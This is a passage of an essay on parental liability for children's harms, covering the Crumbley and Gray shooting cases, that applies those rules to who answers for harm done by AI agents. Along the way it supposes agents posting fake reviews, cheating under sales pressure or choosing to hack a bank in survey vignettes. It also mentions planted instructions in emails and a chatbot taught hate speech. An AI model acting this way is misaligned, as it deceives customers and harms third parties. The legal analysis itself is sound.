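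The Georgia judges also reviewed earlier cases, which show how specific a warning has to be. The parents of a five-year-old who hurt a playmate with a golf club could be liable because he had injured someone with a club before. But parents whose child threw a butcher knife at someone were not liable, even though the child had once thrown a pocket knife at a wall. Two school suspensions did not give another child's parents reason to expect a serious assault, because the earlier incidents were ordinary schoolyard trouble. A jury could find, even without an earlier incident, that parents who left a loaded pistol within reach of an unsupervised twelve-year-old should have expected harm.

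Some of these distinctions seem too fine, since a parent who has seen a child throw one knife has some reason to worry that the child will throw another. But under a looser test, almost any misbehaviour would count as a warning of whatever harm followed, and parents of difficult children would be liable for nearly all the harm their children did.

A rule that depends on knowledge might also encourage parents not to look. The Georgia test reduces that risk because it covers what parents should have known. The Athearns never opened the page, but that didn't help them because the school's form had already described it. A deployer who reads a report that an AI agent is doing harm and leaves it running could expect to be treated little better.

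Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar view in 2012, in the case of a thirteen-year-old boy who had shared more than a thousand music files online. His parents had told him that this was illegal and had forbidden it. Lower courts thought they should also have checked his computer. The Federal Court disagreed, holding that parents need not monitor a generally obedient child until they have some concrete sign that he is breaking the rule.

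### When parents go to prison

American prosecutors have recently gone further and charged a few parents with crimes over shootings by their children. Ethan Crumbley was fifteen when he killed four students at Oxford High School in Michigan on November 30, 2021. His parents, James and Jennifer, did not know of his plan, but they had recently bought him the pistol, and police later found the family's gun locks still in their packaging. On the morning of the shooting, he drew a gun and a bleeding body on a worksheet and wrote "The thoughts won't stop Help me", and the school called his parents in. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals (2023), a counsellor recommended taking him out of school to get help, and they declined. They did not mention the gun or look in his backpack, and he began shooting about two hours later.

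Prosecutors charged both parents with involuntary manslaughter, which in Michigan can mean causing a death through gross negligence. Part of the charge followed section 316 of the *Restatement* almost word for word, so a rule for deciding who owes damages became part of a case that could send the parents to prison. The added requirement of gross negligence was meant to prevent convictions for ordinary carelessness.

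The parents argued that their son's decision to murder broke the link between their conduct and the deaths. The Michigan Court of Appeals agreed that someone else's deliberate crime usually breaks that link, because people usually cannot foresee such a crime. But the link remains if a reasonable person in the parents' position would have foreseen it. The judges found enough evidence of this for a trial, and the state's highest court declined to hear James's appeal in *People of the State of Michigan v James Robert Crumbley* (2023). Separate juries convicted the parents in 2024 on four counts each, and both received ten to fifteen years.

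The test excludes some defendants. In *People v Aiyash* (2024), which did not involve a parent, the Michigan Court of Appeals refused to hold a man criminally liable for a killing because he could not reasonably have foreseen that someone else would shoot the victim.

Colin Gray's case in Georgia went further than the Crumbleys'. His son Colt was fourteen when he killed two students and two teachers at Apalachee High School in September 2024, using a rifle his father had given him for Christmas. According to the prosecutor, quoted in AJC's *Apalachee High shooter’s dad gets 15 years in prison* (2026), police had warned Gray in 2023 to restrict his son's access to guns, and he bought the rifle months later. Photographs and articles about an earlier school massacre hung on the boy's bedroom wall. Brumback's *Father who gave gun to Apalachee High School shooter sentenced* (2026) reports that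 the boy's mother told investigators she had asked Gray weeks before the shooting to lock up the guns.

In March 2026, a jury convicted Gray on all 29 counts, including two of second-degree murder. He was the first American parent convicted of murder over a school shooting by their child. As Brumback explains, second-degree murder in Georgia means causing a child's death by committing cruelty to children, and it does not require an intention to kill. The two teachers who died were adults, so the same conduct was involuntary manslaughter in their cases.

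Judge Nicholas Primm sentenced Gray to fifteen years on July 30, 2026, two days after sentencing Colt to life without parole. The law allowed anything from ten years' probation to 243 years in prison. Prosecutors asked for eighty years, and the defence asked for ten years in prison followed by ten on probation. *Apalachee High School shooter’s father seeks new trial in his novel case* (Manins, 2026) reports that Gray's lawyers filed for a new trial the following week, arguing that the verdict went strongly against the evidence.

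### Does this punish parents for someone else's choice?

Jennifer Crumbley's lawyer, Michael Dezsi, told Michigan Public (2025) that no state law allowed prosecutors to charge her for the intentional crimes of a third person, whether her son or anybody else. In June 2025 a judge refused both parents new trials. WEMU's *Crumbley conviction challenge headed to Michigan Court of Appeals* (2025) reports that they had accused prosecutors of hiding agreements with key witnesses. Jennifer then appealed. CBS News' *Jennifer Crumbley asks appeals court to throw out her involuntary manslaughter convictions* reports that her lawyers also objected that prosecutors had charged her son, Ethan, as an adult while charging her with failing to control her minor child. Both parents were still in prison in July 2026.

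The two charges are less inconsistent than they sound. A fifteen-year-old can understand that murder is wrong while his parents still decide whether he has a gun. Blaming the parents also doesn't reduce his blame, since criminal law allows a death to have several causes. The stronger inconsistency is between Ethan's treatment as an adult and the Supreme Court's reasons for blaming adolescents less.

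Judge Michael Riordan voted to let the Crumbley case proceed, but he took the broader objection seriously. In *People of the State of Michigan v James Robert Crumbley*, Riordan (2023) wrote that guilt is personal and that poor parenting is not a crime. He saw no principled reason why giving a troubled teenager a gun should automatically make parents criminals, any more than giving him a car. The drawing was decisive for him because it showed the parents that their son was thinking about shooting another person. The school's counsellor had also seen it, but did not know that the boy had a pistol at home. Without such specific evidence, Riordan thought, the case might easily have been decided differently.

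Gray's jury heard about a police warning, what was on Colt's bedroom wall and his mother's pleas, spread over more than a year, but there was no drawing from the morning of the attack. Gray's lawyer, Brian Hobbs, said that Gray had been trying to get his son treatment and that Colt had hidden how deeply he was involved in an online community obsessed with mass shooters. He also said that the warning signs came between long stretches of normal life. Hobbs has a fair point about hindsight, since warning signs are easy to pick out once everyone knows what followed. But Gray did not need to predict a school shooting to see that a boy in that condition should not have a rifle. Judge Primm told him that he should at least have expected a suicide.

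According to CBS News (2026), Primm also listed Gray's failures as a parent at the hearing and told him that the jury had not convicted him for those. Primm said it had convicted him because "the warning lights were flashing brighter and brighter" and Gray had not got his son help. On this view, Gray was punished for his own choice to arm his son and leave him armed, which is a good answer to the claim that he was punished for what Colt did.

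This reasoning does less to justify the length of the sentence. Another father who ignored the same warnings and bought the same rifle would probably not go to prison if his son never fired it at anyone. The two fathers would be treated differently only because their sons made different choices. Criminal law often makes punishment depend on results, as it does with dangerous drivers, but the objection to doing so has some force when the result is another person's deliberate act.

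It is uncertain whether these cases will spread beyond guns. A Michigan judge dismissed an involuntary manslaughter case against the mother of a teenage driver who killed an eighteen-year-old in 2023. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Grosse Pointe mother appeals dismissal of involuntary manslaughter case* that the victim's mother has appealed.

### Does holding parents liable reduce youth crime?

Georgia's legislators said they wanted to control delinquency, but few researchers have measured whether statutes like theirs do so. The effect would be difficult to measure. States adopted the statutes at different times, often because people were worried about crime, so a simple comparison of states with and without them would prove little. The effect may also be small, because many parents have probably never heard of the statutes, the sums are limited, and parents may hardly notice when an insurer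 pays.

Studies of related measures give mixed results. In *Positive Parenting* (2002), Deborah Ghate and Marcelo Ramella evaluated parenting programmes in England and Wales, which most parents attended voluntarily and some under a court order. The share of young people convicted of an offence fell from 89 percent in the year before the programme to about 62 percent in the year after. But the study had no comparison group, and some improvement would probably have followed anyway, because families tend to enter such programmes when things are at their worst.

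Financial penalties may increase reoffending. For a 2017 article, Alex Piquero and Wesley Jennings followed more than a thousand young offenders in one Pennsylvania county. They found that those who owed money to the justice system were more likely to reoffend, even after accounting for other differences between them. Families often help pay such debts. The study did not examine parental liability, and the young people who owed money may have differed in ways nobody recorded. Still, its findings are a reason to doubt that taking money from a struggling family will make its children behave better.

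The most encouraging evidence comes from laws that punish adults for leaving guns where children can get them. In *Child Access Prevention Laws and Juvenile Firearm-Related Homicides* (2021), the economists Mark Anderson, Joseph Sabia and Erdal Tekin used FBI records from 1985 to 2013 to compare states before and after they passed such laws. Gun homicides by juveniles fell by about 17 percent. Gun homicides by adults and non-gun homicides by juveniles did not change, which makes it more likely that the laws caused the fall. The effect came mainly from states with the strictest storage rules.

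These laws require adults to take one specific precaution before anyone is hurt, and a parent can comply by locking up the gun. Under general parental liability, a parent may have to pay $10,000 for his son's vandalism, but the law doesn't specify how he should prevent it. Michigan had no safe-storage law when the Crumbleys bought their son a pistol. Its legislature passed one in 2023, and it took effect the following February, a week after a jury convicted Jennifer Crumbley.

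## Who stands in the parent's place for an AI agent?

James and Jennifer Crumbley lived with their son, bought him the gun, and saw his drawing on the morning of the shooting. An AI agent rarely has anyone who knows and controls so much. The developer trained the model but may never learn what a particular customer does with it. The deployer sets the agent's permissions but did not shape its tendencies. The user instructs the agent, often knowing little about its training or permissions. Several proposals divide responsibility among the three according to how much each shaped the agent.

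### Five layers of intention

Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, gives one of the most detailed of these proposals in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026). He points out that before a model can learn anything, someone has to choose an objective function, a formula that scores the model's outputs and so determines what training rewards. People make further choices at every later stage. Hilbert sorts these choices into five layers and gives each a parallel in bringing up a child.

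| Layer | Who acts | What they decide | Child-rearing parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | Investor, developer | What training rewards | Parents' basic choices of language, values and culture |
| 1. Training | Developer | Data, model design and feedback | Upbringing and schooling, with rewards and discipline |
| 2. Deployment | Provider, deployer | Purpose, audience, standing instructions and safeguards | The rules of a school or club |
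| 3. Use | User | Particular requests | Directions from a teacher, coach, friend or acquaintance |
| 4. Oversight after deployment | User, operator | Whether to watch for harm and step in | Correcting the child when something goes wrong |

Suppose the sales agent posts fake reviews. The developer chose an objective that rewarded sales (layer 0) and used feedback that never penalised dishonesty (layer 1). The deployer gave the agent accounts that could post reviews (layer 2), the user demanded a million dollars within months (layer 3), and somebody ignored the first customer complaints (layer 4). Hilbert thinks that because people made all these choices, a court can assign responsibility without deciding whether the agent is conscious or should be a legal person.

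At each layer, he would have the court consider attribution, causation and apportionment. For attribution, the court would ask what the party chose to do and how closely its intention matched the harmful result. For causation, it would ask whether the choice contributed to the harm, whether the party could have foreseen that kind of harm, and whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced it. For apportionment, it would set each party's share. If the court cannot separate the shares, the victim can collect the whole sum from any of the parties.

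Attribution would probably count least against the user in the case of the fake reviews, because the user wanted money and said nothing about reviews. Causation would depend partly on whether the deployer could have let the agent sell without letting it post reviews. If the developer and the deployer both knew that the agent cheated under pressure, each might owe a substantial share.

A victim may struggle to prove any of this, because the companies hold the evidence. Hilbert proposes presuming that a system is defective when it causes a foreseeable kind of harm, and letting the company prove that it took adequate care. German law similarly makes parents disprove their own fault. Such a rule is easier to justify for AI companies, because they keep records of their training and testing that few parents could match.

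### Dice and degrees of intent

Hilbert grades blame by how specific a party's intention was, and he explains this with dice. A manufacturer whose die can land on only one face knows what every roll will show, and so intends each result. The maker of a fair die chooses the odds but not the result of any one roll. If five identical rolls in a row caused damage, the maker would not have intended it but could have calculated the risk. A clear warning might be enough to shift responsibility to the person rolling the die.

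Hilbert puts the chance of five identical rolls at 0.01 percent. That is roughly right for five sixes, but the chance that all five match, whatever the number, is 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08 percent. Someone who keeps rolling will get such a run after about 1,555 rolls on average. A family playing a board game might never see one, while a busy casino could see one every day. A warning that satisfies the maker's duty to the family may therefore not excuse the casino, even though both use the same die.

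Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The developer does not choose which answer a particular user gets, but it shapes the odds of every answer. It can be at fault for making a harmful kind of answer too likely, or for failing to disclose the risk. Even small odds matter when a product has many users. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert calculates that this is 630,000 of its 900 million weekly users. The estimate does not measure how many of them ChatGPT harmed, but OpenAI could hardly claim that it did not expect such users.

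Comparing a developer to a die-maker makes the developer's task look easier than it is. Anyone can calculate a fair die's odds, but a developer has to estimate a model's odds by testing, and the results may not hold in situations unlike the tests. A developer that tested widely and found no problem therefore has a better excuse than a die-maker who never calculated the odds.

### Does tracing an intention show fault?

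Hilbert claims that the chain of human intention behind an AI system can weaken but never breaks. He allows one exception, a system that replaces its own objective with one that does not derive from any earlier human choice, and he says no such system exists. In his view, having one model grade another during training lengthens the chain without breaking it, because people set up the grader.

This account of where AI systems come from is hard to dispute, but the same is true of many things for which nobody blames the maker. A robber who escapes by car relies on a manufacturer who intended to build the car and an instructor who intended to teach him to drive. A court would need more than those intentions to decide whether the manufacturer or the instructor had done wrong.

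Hilbert gives the example of an American algorithm for choosing patients who needed extra care, which favoured white patients over sicker Black patients. Its designers had used past healthcare costs as a measure of medical need, although less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Tracing the intention leads quickly to the designers and their choice of costs, but this doesn't settle whether they were at fault, since they meant to find people who needed help. The answer depends on whether a careful designer would have checked that costs were a fair measure of need.

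Hilbert also appeals to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense for people to deny intending the means they take to their chosen end. Her principle works against a burglar who says he wanted only the jewels and never meant to break the window. But when someone uses an AI agent, the agent chooses the means to the user's end, and the user may not know what they are, so the principle does not show that the user intended them.

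Oversight after deployment also fits the theory badly. Hilbert cites the Athearns' case, about the fake Facebook profile, as a model for a company's duty to act once it learns that its agent is doing harm. The comparison is good, but the Athearns' alleged fault was doing too little. Negligence often means not thinking about a risk at all, and calling that an intention does not strengthen the case against a careless parent or company.

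Hilbert concedes that unpredictability reduces culpability, and that liability depends on whether people's choices made a category of harm foreseeable. Courts already use largely the same tests for negligence and defective products. His layers are still useful as a list of people to question, and they make it harder for a company to say that the machine acted alone. But Sparrow already accepted that people had deliberately built his imagined aircraft. He asked whether it was fair to blame them for an attack they could not predict, and Hilbert's layers do not settle that question.

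Hilbert is confident that existing law can handle most cases. He discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, so he is not a detached observer. When the cause of harm is uncertain, he suggests using pooled funds alongside liability for fault. One model is the American vaccine fund, which collects a tax on every dose. About 60 percent of its awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. Such a fund can pay victims without anyone having to decide whose intention led to the harm.

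### Does more autonomy raise or lower the maker's share?

The European Parliament considered opposite answers to this question within a year. Mady Delvaux, the member responsible for its proposals on robots, wrote the first draft in 2016. Out-Law News quotes her as proposing that other parties should be less responsible the more a robot could learn or act alone, but that its "teacher" should be more responsible the longer its "education" had lasted. In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, Delvaux (2016) also wanted rules on how a machine itself could be partly or entirely responsible for what it did.

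The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission to propose legislation, says that a trainer's responsibility should grow with the robot's autonomy, its ability to learn and the length of its training. It adds that, at least for now, responsibility must lie with a human. Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions.

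Members kept one idea that would make machines themselves responsible, asking the Commission to consider treating the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. Dešić (2025), in *Legal Personhood for AI*, recounts that more than 250 experts warned against this in an open letter in 2018. A year later, an expert group set up by the Commission found that robots didn't need this status, because existing people and companies could answer for the damage.

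The resolution's rule about trainers is sensible in one respect, because whoever teaches a machine to act alone has more influence over it than someone who merely switches it on. But length of training is a poor measure of that influence. A developer might spend three extra months teaching an agent to be honest, and it would be odd to increase the developer's liability for that. The rule also requires identifying the trainer. Members distinguished skills a robot acquires through training from skills it teaches itself, but an AI agent may combine the two in a single act.

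Shrestha, in *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, offers a test with two steps for dividing liability between a machine's manufacturer and its user. The court first asks whether the harm came from an automated system or an autonomous one. An automated system follows instructions that someone wrote in advance, like a thermostat that starts the cooling at a set temperature. Ordinary product liability and negligence law can deal with it. An autonomous system learns from data and chooses its own way to complete a task. If its own judgment caused the harm, the court weighs four factors:

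- whether the manufacturer or the user could have foreseen the harm
- what precautions each of them took
- how long each of them controlled the system, and how much training it received from them
- what the customs of the industry and the place allowed

Shrestha applies the test to an imaginary AI physician in intensive care. It has worked at one hospital for twenty years with a perfect record when it gives a comatose patient a fatal overdose. The manufacturer's only software update came ten years earlier. Shrestha thinks a court could well hold the hospital liable. The hospital knew that the system was giving drugs to such patients, could have required a doctor to approve higher doses, and had influenced the system for two decades. If the overdose had come a few weeks after delivery, the time factor would have counted against the manufacturer. With different facts, the court might hold both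 liable, or neither.

The hospital's twenty years of influence matter only if the system kept learning there, which many of today's AI agents would not do. A deployer that retrains the model on its own data, or lets it build up a memory of past cases, has more of the influence that Shrestha had in mind. But after twenty years of use, the staff should also know where the system tends to go wrong, which is a better reason than influence to expect precautions from them.

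The test's first step has also become less useful. Shrestha expected courts to stop there in most cases, because autonomous systems were rare. AI agents now routinely choose their own actions, so many cases would reach the balancing stage. Manufacturers would often want that, since product liability can apply without fault and a balancing test might spare them from liability altogether. In Shrestha's example, the defendants must prove that the harm came from the system's own judgment, which limits this tactic.

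Hilbert's position falls between the draft and the resolution. He argues that more autonomy makes the developer's intention less specific, which makes the developer less culpable for any one act. But the developer still answers for foreseeable kinds of harm. He quotes a less demanding view from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who compares programmers to parents and writes that "at some point, the speech is no longer the programmer's".

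Lessig's comparison is appealing because parents answer for less as their children grow up. In the Netherlands, parents usually stop being liable when a child turns sixteen, and the child is liable instead. An AI agent, however, cannot take over any of the developer's liability, so if greater autonomy reduced the developer's share without increasing the deployer's or the user's, the victim would bear more of the loss.

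Much of the disagreement comes from using "more autonomous" to describe the results of two different decisions. A developer can make an agent more autonomous by training it to work for days without help, and a deployer can do so by no longer requiring someone to approve its purchases. It seems fairer to assign a larger share of responsibility to whoever made the decision that mattered to the harm. If the agent bought stolen goods because nobody was checking, that would usually be the deployer. According to Dešić, the EU's 2024 product liability directive also ties liability to control, extending a manufacturer's liability through the period in which it keeps control of the product.

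### Parents, schools, lenders and strangers

Hilbert compares the people behind an AI agent to a parent who lets a fifteen-year-old practise driving. He writes that such a parent is liable, whether for owning the car, teaching carelessly, handing over the car or failing to supervise, and he matches these grounds to four of his layers. But the example gives one person several roles and treats liability as certain. In the case of the boy with a learner's permit, the Virginia judges considered such grounds separately, and only the claim that his mother was inattentive went forward.

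American parents can be liable for failing to control a child, but hardly ever for raising a dishonest or violent one. Even in the Crumbley and Gray cases, judges said that poor parenting was not the crime. A developer's main role is to form an AI agent's character, so a court that copied this rule without considering the reasons for it would be too lenient with developers.

The reasons for going easy on parents mostly do not apply to developers. Nobody can say how a child would have turned out with a different upbringing, and judges are reluctant to inspect family life, but a developer can compare two versions of a model before releasing either. Hilbert cites a child-safety test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8 percent for avoiding emotional grooming and manipulation, GPT-5.2 scored 90 percent, and the later GPT-5.4 scored 77 percent. The case for holding developers liable therefore rests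 more on their ability to test a model and withhold it than on their resemblance to parents.

A deployer is more like a school. A school sets rules, supervises for part of the day and has to act on what it learns, though it does not form most of a child's character. It may also not know everything relevant. The counsellor who saw Ethan Crumbley's drawing did not know about the pistol. The developer of an AI agent may know how often it cheats, while the deployer knows which bank accounts it can reach. If the developer hides a bad test result, the deployer is in much the same position as the counsellor.

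An adult who lends a child a car controls one dangerous thing at one moment. Negligent entrustment depends on what that adult knew about the borrower, so it can apply to someone who had no part in the child's upbringing. Deployers are in the same position when they give an agent access to a payment system, and users can be too if they hand over a password or credit card. Someone who does this after watching the agent invent a purchase has been careless, but someone who had seen nothing go wrong and trusted the deployer's assurances probably has not.

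The stranger who leads a child astray may want the harm that the others were trying to prevent. Shrestha describes a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that was designed to learn from its conversations. Users fed it hate speech, and it soon produced its own, including Holocaust denial. Shrestha asks whether an injured person could prove that the users, or Microsoft, had caused this. Under juvenile law, both could be responsible. A man who recruits a child for a burglary is guilty, and a parent who knew what he was like and left the child with him may also be liable. Microsoft chose to let strangers teach its chatbot. A deployer takes a similar risk when its agent reads emails from unknown senders, because those emails may contain planted instructions.

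The word "user" can hide these differences. In Shrestha's example, the user is a hospital that supervised the system for twenty years. Hilbert's layer of use includes both customers with ordinary requests and people who deliberately provoke harm. Someone who tells an agent to rob a bank is in the stranger's place, while someone who asks it for help with a budget is more like a neighbour who sends someone else's child to the shop and has little reason to expect a crime.

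### Whom do people blame?

Ordinary people distinguish between these two kinds of user. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with participants in Britain and the United States, fifty in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Each participant read a version of a story in which a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at an invented bank. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen them.

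The table shows the average ratings for causing the losses. In the misuse versions, the user told the AI to hack the bank. In the misalignment versions, the user asked only for money and the AI decided to hack.

| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 82 | 62 | Not mentioned |
| Misalignment | 51 | 80 | Not mentioned |
| AI chose both the goal and the method | 48 | 78 | Not mentioned |
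| Misuse, developer ignored a warning from its own tests | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| Misalignment, developer skipped adequate tests | 38 | 73 | 82 |

Carro and Lagnado measure each difference relative to how much people's answers varied. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. When no developer appeared in the story, participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI for misuse, by 0.52, and the AI as more of a cause than the user for misalignment, by 0.69. The gap in blame for misuse was 0.96, with the user at 87 and the AI at 47. It made almost no difference whether the AI chose the goal as well as the method. Participants seem to have cared more about who decided to commit the crime than about how independent the AI was overall.

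Participants judged people more harshly than machines. One experiment reversed the roles, so that an AI asked a man to make money and he decided to hack the bank. His average blame rating was 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same decision. Even when the AI explicitly told him to hack the accounts, participants rated him as more of a cause than the AI, by about 84 to 56. People might judge an adult who robbed a bank at a child's suggestion in much the same way. Carro and Lagnado propose testing stories about minors but have not yet done so.

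Adding a developer to the misalignment story lowered the user's rating for causing the losses from 51 in the earlier experiment to 38, even though the new version had him go shopping and leave the AI unsupervised. The AI's rating did not fall significantly. The developer's rating was high and similar in both stories, which gives some support to Parliament's view that more autonomy in a machine should not reduce its maker's share of responsibility. But the developer's misconduct also differed between the stories, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of autonomy.

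Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the responsibility gap, because participants kept holding humans responsible even when the AI chose the crime. That conclusion goes too far, because philosophers who worry about the gap ask whether blaming someone would be fair, and a survey can show only whether people do it. The developer was also careless in both stories, so participants may have blamed it for skipping tests or ignoring the results, and not just for making the AI. A version with a careful developer would show whether people think making the AI is enough reason to blame the developer.

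The last experiment is a reason to be cautious about leaving such judgments to a jury's intuition. Carro and Lagnado described the AI in the misalignment story as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. The user's average rating for causing the losses fell to 25, about half the rating when the story described a single AI system, even though the user made the same request in both versions. A jury's view of a user could therefore depend on how many components the lawyers name, which has nothing to do with how carefully the user behaved.

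## Does correction work better than punishment for young offenders?

The founders of the juvenile courts believed that a child who offends needs help more than punishment. Researchers have since tested that belief on tens of thousands of young offenders.

Suppose a county starts locking up fifteen-year-old car thieves for a month. Some boys may hear about it and decide not to steal cars, which is deterrence. The boys in detention cannot steal cars that month, which criminologists call incapacitation. Detention may also change how they behave after release. They might learn to control their tempers, or they might fall behind at school and make new friends who steal cars. The county's crime figures combine all these effects, so a fall in thefts would not prove that the threat had deterred anyone.

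### Court or diversion?

When a teenager commits a fairly minor offence, officials can take the case to court or divert it, perhaps to counselling or community service. They tend to send the more troublesome teenagers to court, and those teenagers would probably offend more anyway. A fair comparison therefore can't leave the choice to officials. *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010) combined 29 experiments that assigned 7,304 young people to court or to an alternative, nearly always at random. All but two took place in the United States.

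The table shows how going to court affected young people's reoffending, according to official records. Effects are in standard deviations, and a negative number means the group sent to court did worse. Where the range in the last column includes zero, chance could explain the result. The second row uses the longest follow-up in each trial. The other rows use the first follow-up, which came after ten or eleven months on average.

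| Trials | Number | Average effect of court | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with usable data | 27 | −0.11 | −0.24 to 0.02 |
| All, at the longest follow-up | 27 | −0.15 | −0.27 to −0.04 |
| Court against release alone | 14 | −0.04 | −0.17 to 0.07 |
| Court against diversion with services | 13 | −0.16 | −0.39 to 0.06 |
| Run by Michigan State University | 12 | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.03 |
| Run by anyone else | 15 | −0.03 | −0.21 to 0.15 |
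| Mostly repeat offenders | 8 | −0.29 | −0.54 to −0.03 |
| First-time offenders only | 3 | 0.31 | −0.11 to 0.73 |

An effect of −0.15 is small. If half of the diverted teenagers offended again, about 57 percent of those who went to court would do so. Still, anyone who expects a judge to keep teenagers from reoffending should find it discouraging that, overall, those who went to court did slightly worse.

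Young people sent to court did hardly any worse than those who were simply let go. The gap was wider when the alternative to court included services such as family counselling. Part of the apparent harm from court may therefore be the benefit of those services, though the ranges for the two comparisons overlap too much to be sure.

The Michigan State trials should also be treated with some caution, because the researchers had helped to develop the diversion programme they tested. Without these trials, the average effect is close to zero. Their programme may have been unusually good, or they may have run it with more enthusiasm than an ordinary county would. About three-quarters of all the experiments date from before 1990, and few reports described what happened to the teenagers in court. Some judges may have dismissed the case.

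Even if release and court worked equally well, release would be preferable because it costs less. But the trials do not justify putting a teenager on a programme when the police would otherwise have let him go. They also cannot show whether other teenagers would offend more if courts took fewer cases.

Court looked most promising for first-time offenders, although only three trials studied them separately. Cauffman, Beardslee and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *Crossroads in juvenile justice*. They followed 1,216 boys in California, Louisiana and Pennsylvania for five years after a first arrest. They chose offences, such as theft and simple assault, for which officials sent roughly half of first offenders to court. They expected court to do harm and thought it unethical to assign boys to it at random, so they weighted the results to make boys sent to court match the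 others on 33 characteristics, including intelligence, earlier offending and attitudes to the police.

Police rearrested about 60 percent of the boys who had gone to court and 43 percent of those who had been diverted. In the court group, 28 percent spent time locked up and 71 percent finished high school, compared with 17 percent and 78 percent of the diverted group. Boys who had gone to court also reported more violence and more delinquent friends, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the overall offending they reported.

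Some of the gap in arrests may therefore come from police watching one group more closely. Another reason to suspect this is that police rearrested 53 percent of the study's Black and Hispanic boys but only 36 percent of its white boys, even though the boys' own reports showed no racial or ethnic difference in offending. Most research on young offenders relies on arrest records, which are a flawed measure of behaviour.

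Weighting also corrects only for differences that researchers measured. A probation officer may have diverted a boy because he seemed frightened and sorry, and such a boy might have stayed out of trouble either way. Three trials with such a wide range of possible effects are weak evidence that court helps first offenders, but they are still a reason not to attribute the whole gap of seventeen percentage points to court.

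### A month in detention

Judges usually detain the teenagers who already seem to be heading for prison, so simply comparing them with other young offenders makes detention look worse than it is. *Juvenile Incarceration, Human Capital and Future Crime* (Aizer and Doyle, 2015) avoids this problem by using the way Chicago assigned cases to judges, which depended on the order in which cases arrived and who was sitting that day. Some judges detained teenagers more often than others did, so similar teenagers could be treated differently by luck.

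Aizer and Doyle linked ten years of court records, covering more than 35,000 young people, to school and adult prison records. Most stays in detention lasted only one or two months. They estimated that detention cut the chance of finishing high school by about 13 percentage points and raised the chance of entering an adult prison by age twenty-five by 23 points. When they compared detained teenagers with other pupils from the same neighbourhoods, the gaps were 39 and 41 points, but much of that larger difference arose because the teenagers who were detained already differed from those who weren't.

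These estimates apply to borderline cases, in which the choice of judge determined whether a teenager was detained. They provide little evidence about teenagers whom every judge would have detained. The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction. The strictest judges detained teenagers only 12 percentage points more often than the most lenient, and being assigned the strictest judge raised the chance of adult prison by about 3 points. To estimate from this that detention itself raised the chance by 23 points, Aizer and Doyle had to assume that judges influenced teenagers only through the decision to detain them, and that a judge who was strict about one kind of offence was not lenient about another.

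Disrupted schooling seems to explain part of the damage. Few teenagers went back to school after detention, and schools were more likely to classify those who did as having an emotional or behavioural disorder. The effects were strongest at fifteen and sixteen, when a month's absence can easily lead to dropping out.

Harsher adult sentences for people with juvenile records probably explain little of this effect. Nearly everyone who came before the juvenile court was found guilty, whether or not they were detained, and adult judges were unlikely to learn of a short stay in the local detention centre. Detention also raised the chance of prison for violent crime by about 15 percentage points, and adult courts usually imprison people for such crimes whatever their past.

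However, a careful 2009 study by the economist Randi Hjalmarsson found that teenagers in Washington State who scored just above the cut-off for a harsher sentence were less likely to reoffend as juveniles than those just below it. Aizer and Doyle acknowledge this result and suggest that the study dealt with different borderline cases, and that juvenile records leave out serious offences that go to adult courts. Both explanations are plausible, but detention in Washington may also have done less harm than detention in Chicago.

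### Trial as an adult

In the 1990s, American legislators made it easier to try teenagers as adults, hoping to reduce violence. *Effects on Violence of Laws and Policies Facilitating the Transfer of Youth* (Hahn, McGowan and colleagues, 2007) reported an independent panel's review of the evidence. Six studies compared teenagers moved to adult court with similar teenagers who stayed in the juvenile system. In the median result, the transferred group committed 34 percent more later crime. The panel recommended against transfer as a way of reducing violence.

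The hardest problem for these studies is that prosecutors and judges pick the worst cases for transfer. In Minnesota, judges transferred 60 percent of the teenagers whom prosecutors proposed, and those teenagers were 26.5 percent more likely to be convicted again than those they kept in juvenile court. The researchers controlled for criminal history, but the judges may well have seen signs of danger that were not in the records.

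A comparison between New York and New Jersey avoids some of this difficulty, because state law determined which court heard each case. New York treated sixteen-year-olds as adults, along with fifteen-year-olds accused of certain serious crimes. New Jersey kept both groups in juvenile court. Jeffrey Fagan compared 400 teenagers from each state, in counties with similar levels of crime and income. Among those who were not locked up, the New York group was 39 percent more likely to be rearrested for violence. Differences in policing could explain some of that gap.

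The other results varied. A Pennsylvania study found a 77 percent increase in violent felony arrests, while one in Washington State found no difference. In Florida, teenagers whose first arrest was for a serious property crime did better after transfer.

Later work has made the average look less certain. Steven Zane, Brandon Welsh and Daniel Mears combined nine studies in *Juvenile Transfer and the Specific Deterrence Hypothesis* (2016) and found no statistically significant effect overall, with large differences between studies. The evidence is therefore too weak to say that adult court makes teenagers a third more likely to offend. But supporters of transfer need evidence that it makes teenagers less likely to offend, and neither review found much.

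### Does the threat of punishment deter teenagers?

A punishment that makes its recipients worse could still prevent crime if it frightened enough other people. The best-known argument for this deterrent effect is in *Juvenile Crime and Punishment* (1997), where the economist Levitt tried to explain why violent crime had grown so much faster among the young. Between 1978 and 1993, arrests for violent crime rose 79 percent among juveniles and 31 percent among adults. Over the same years, by one crude measure, juvenile punishment went from about as severe as adult punishment to half as severe. Levitt calculated that this change could account for 60 percent of the difference in growth.

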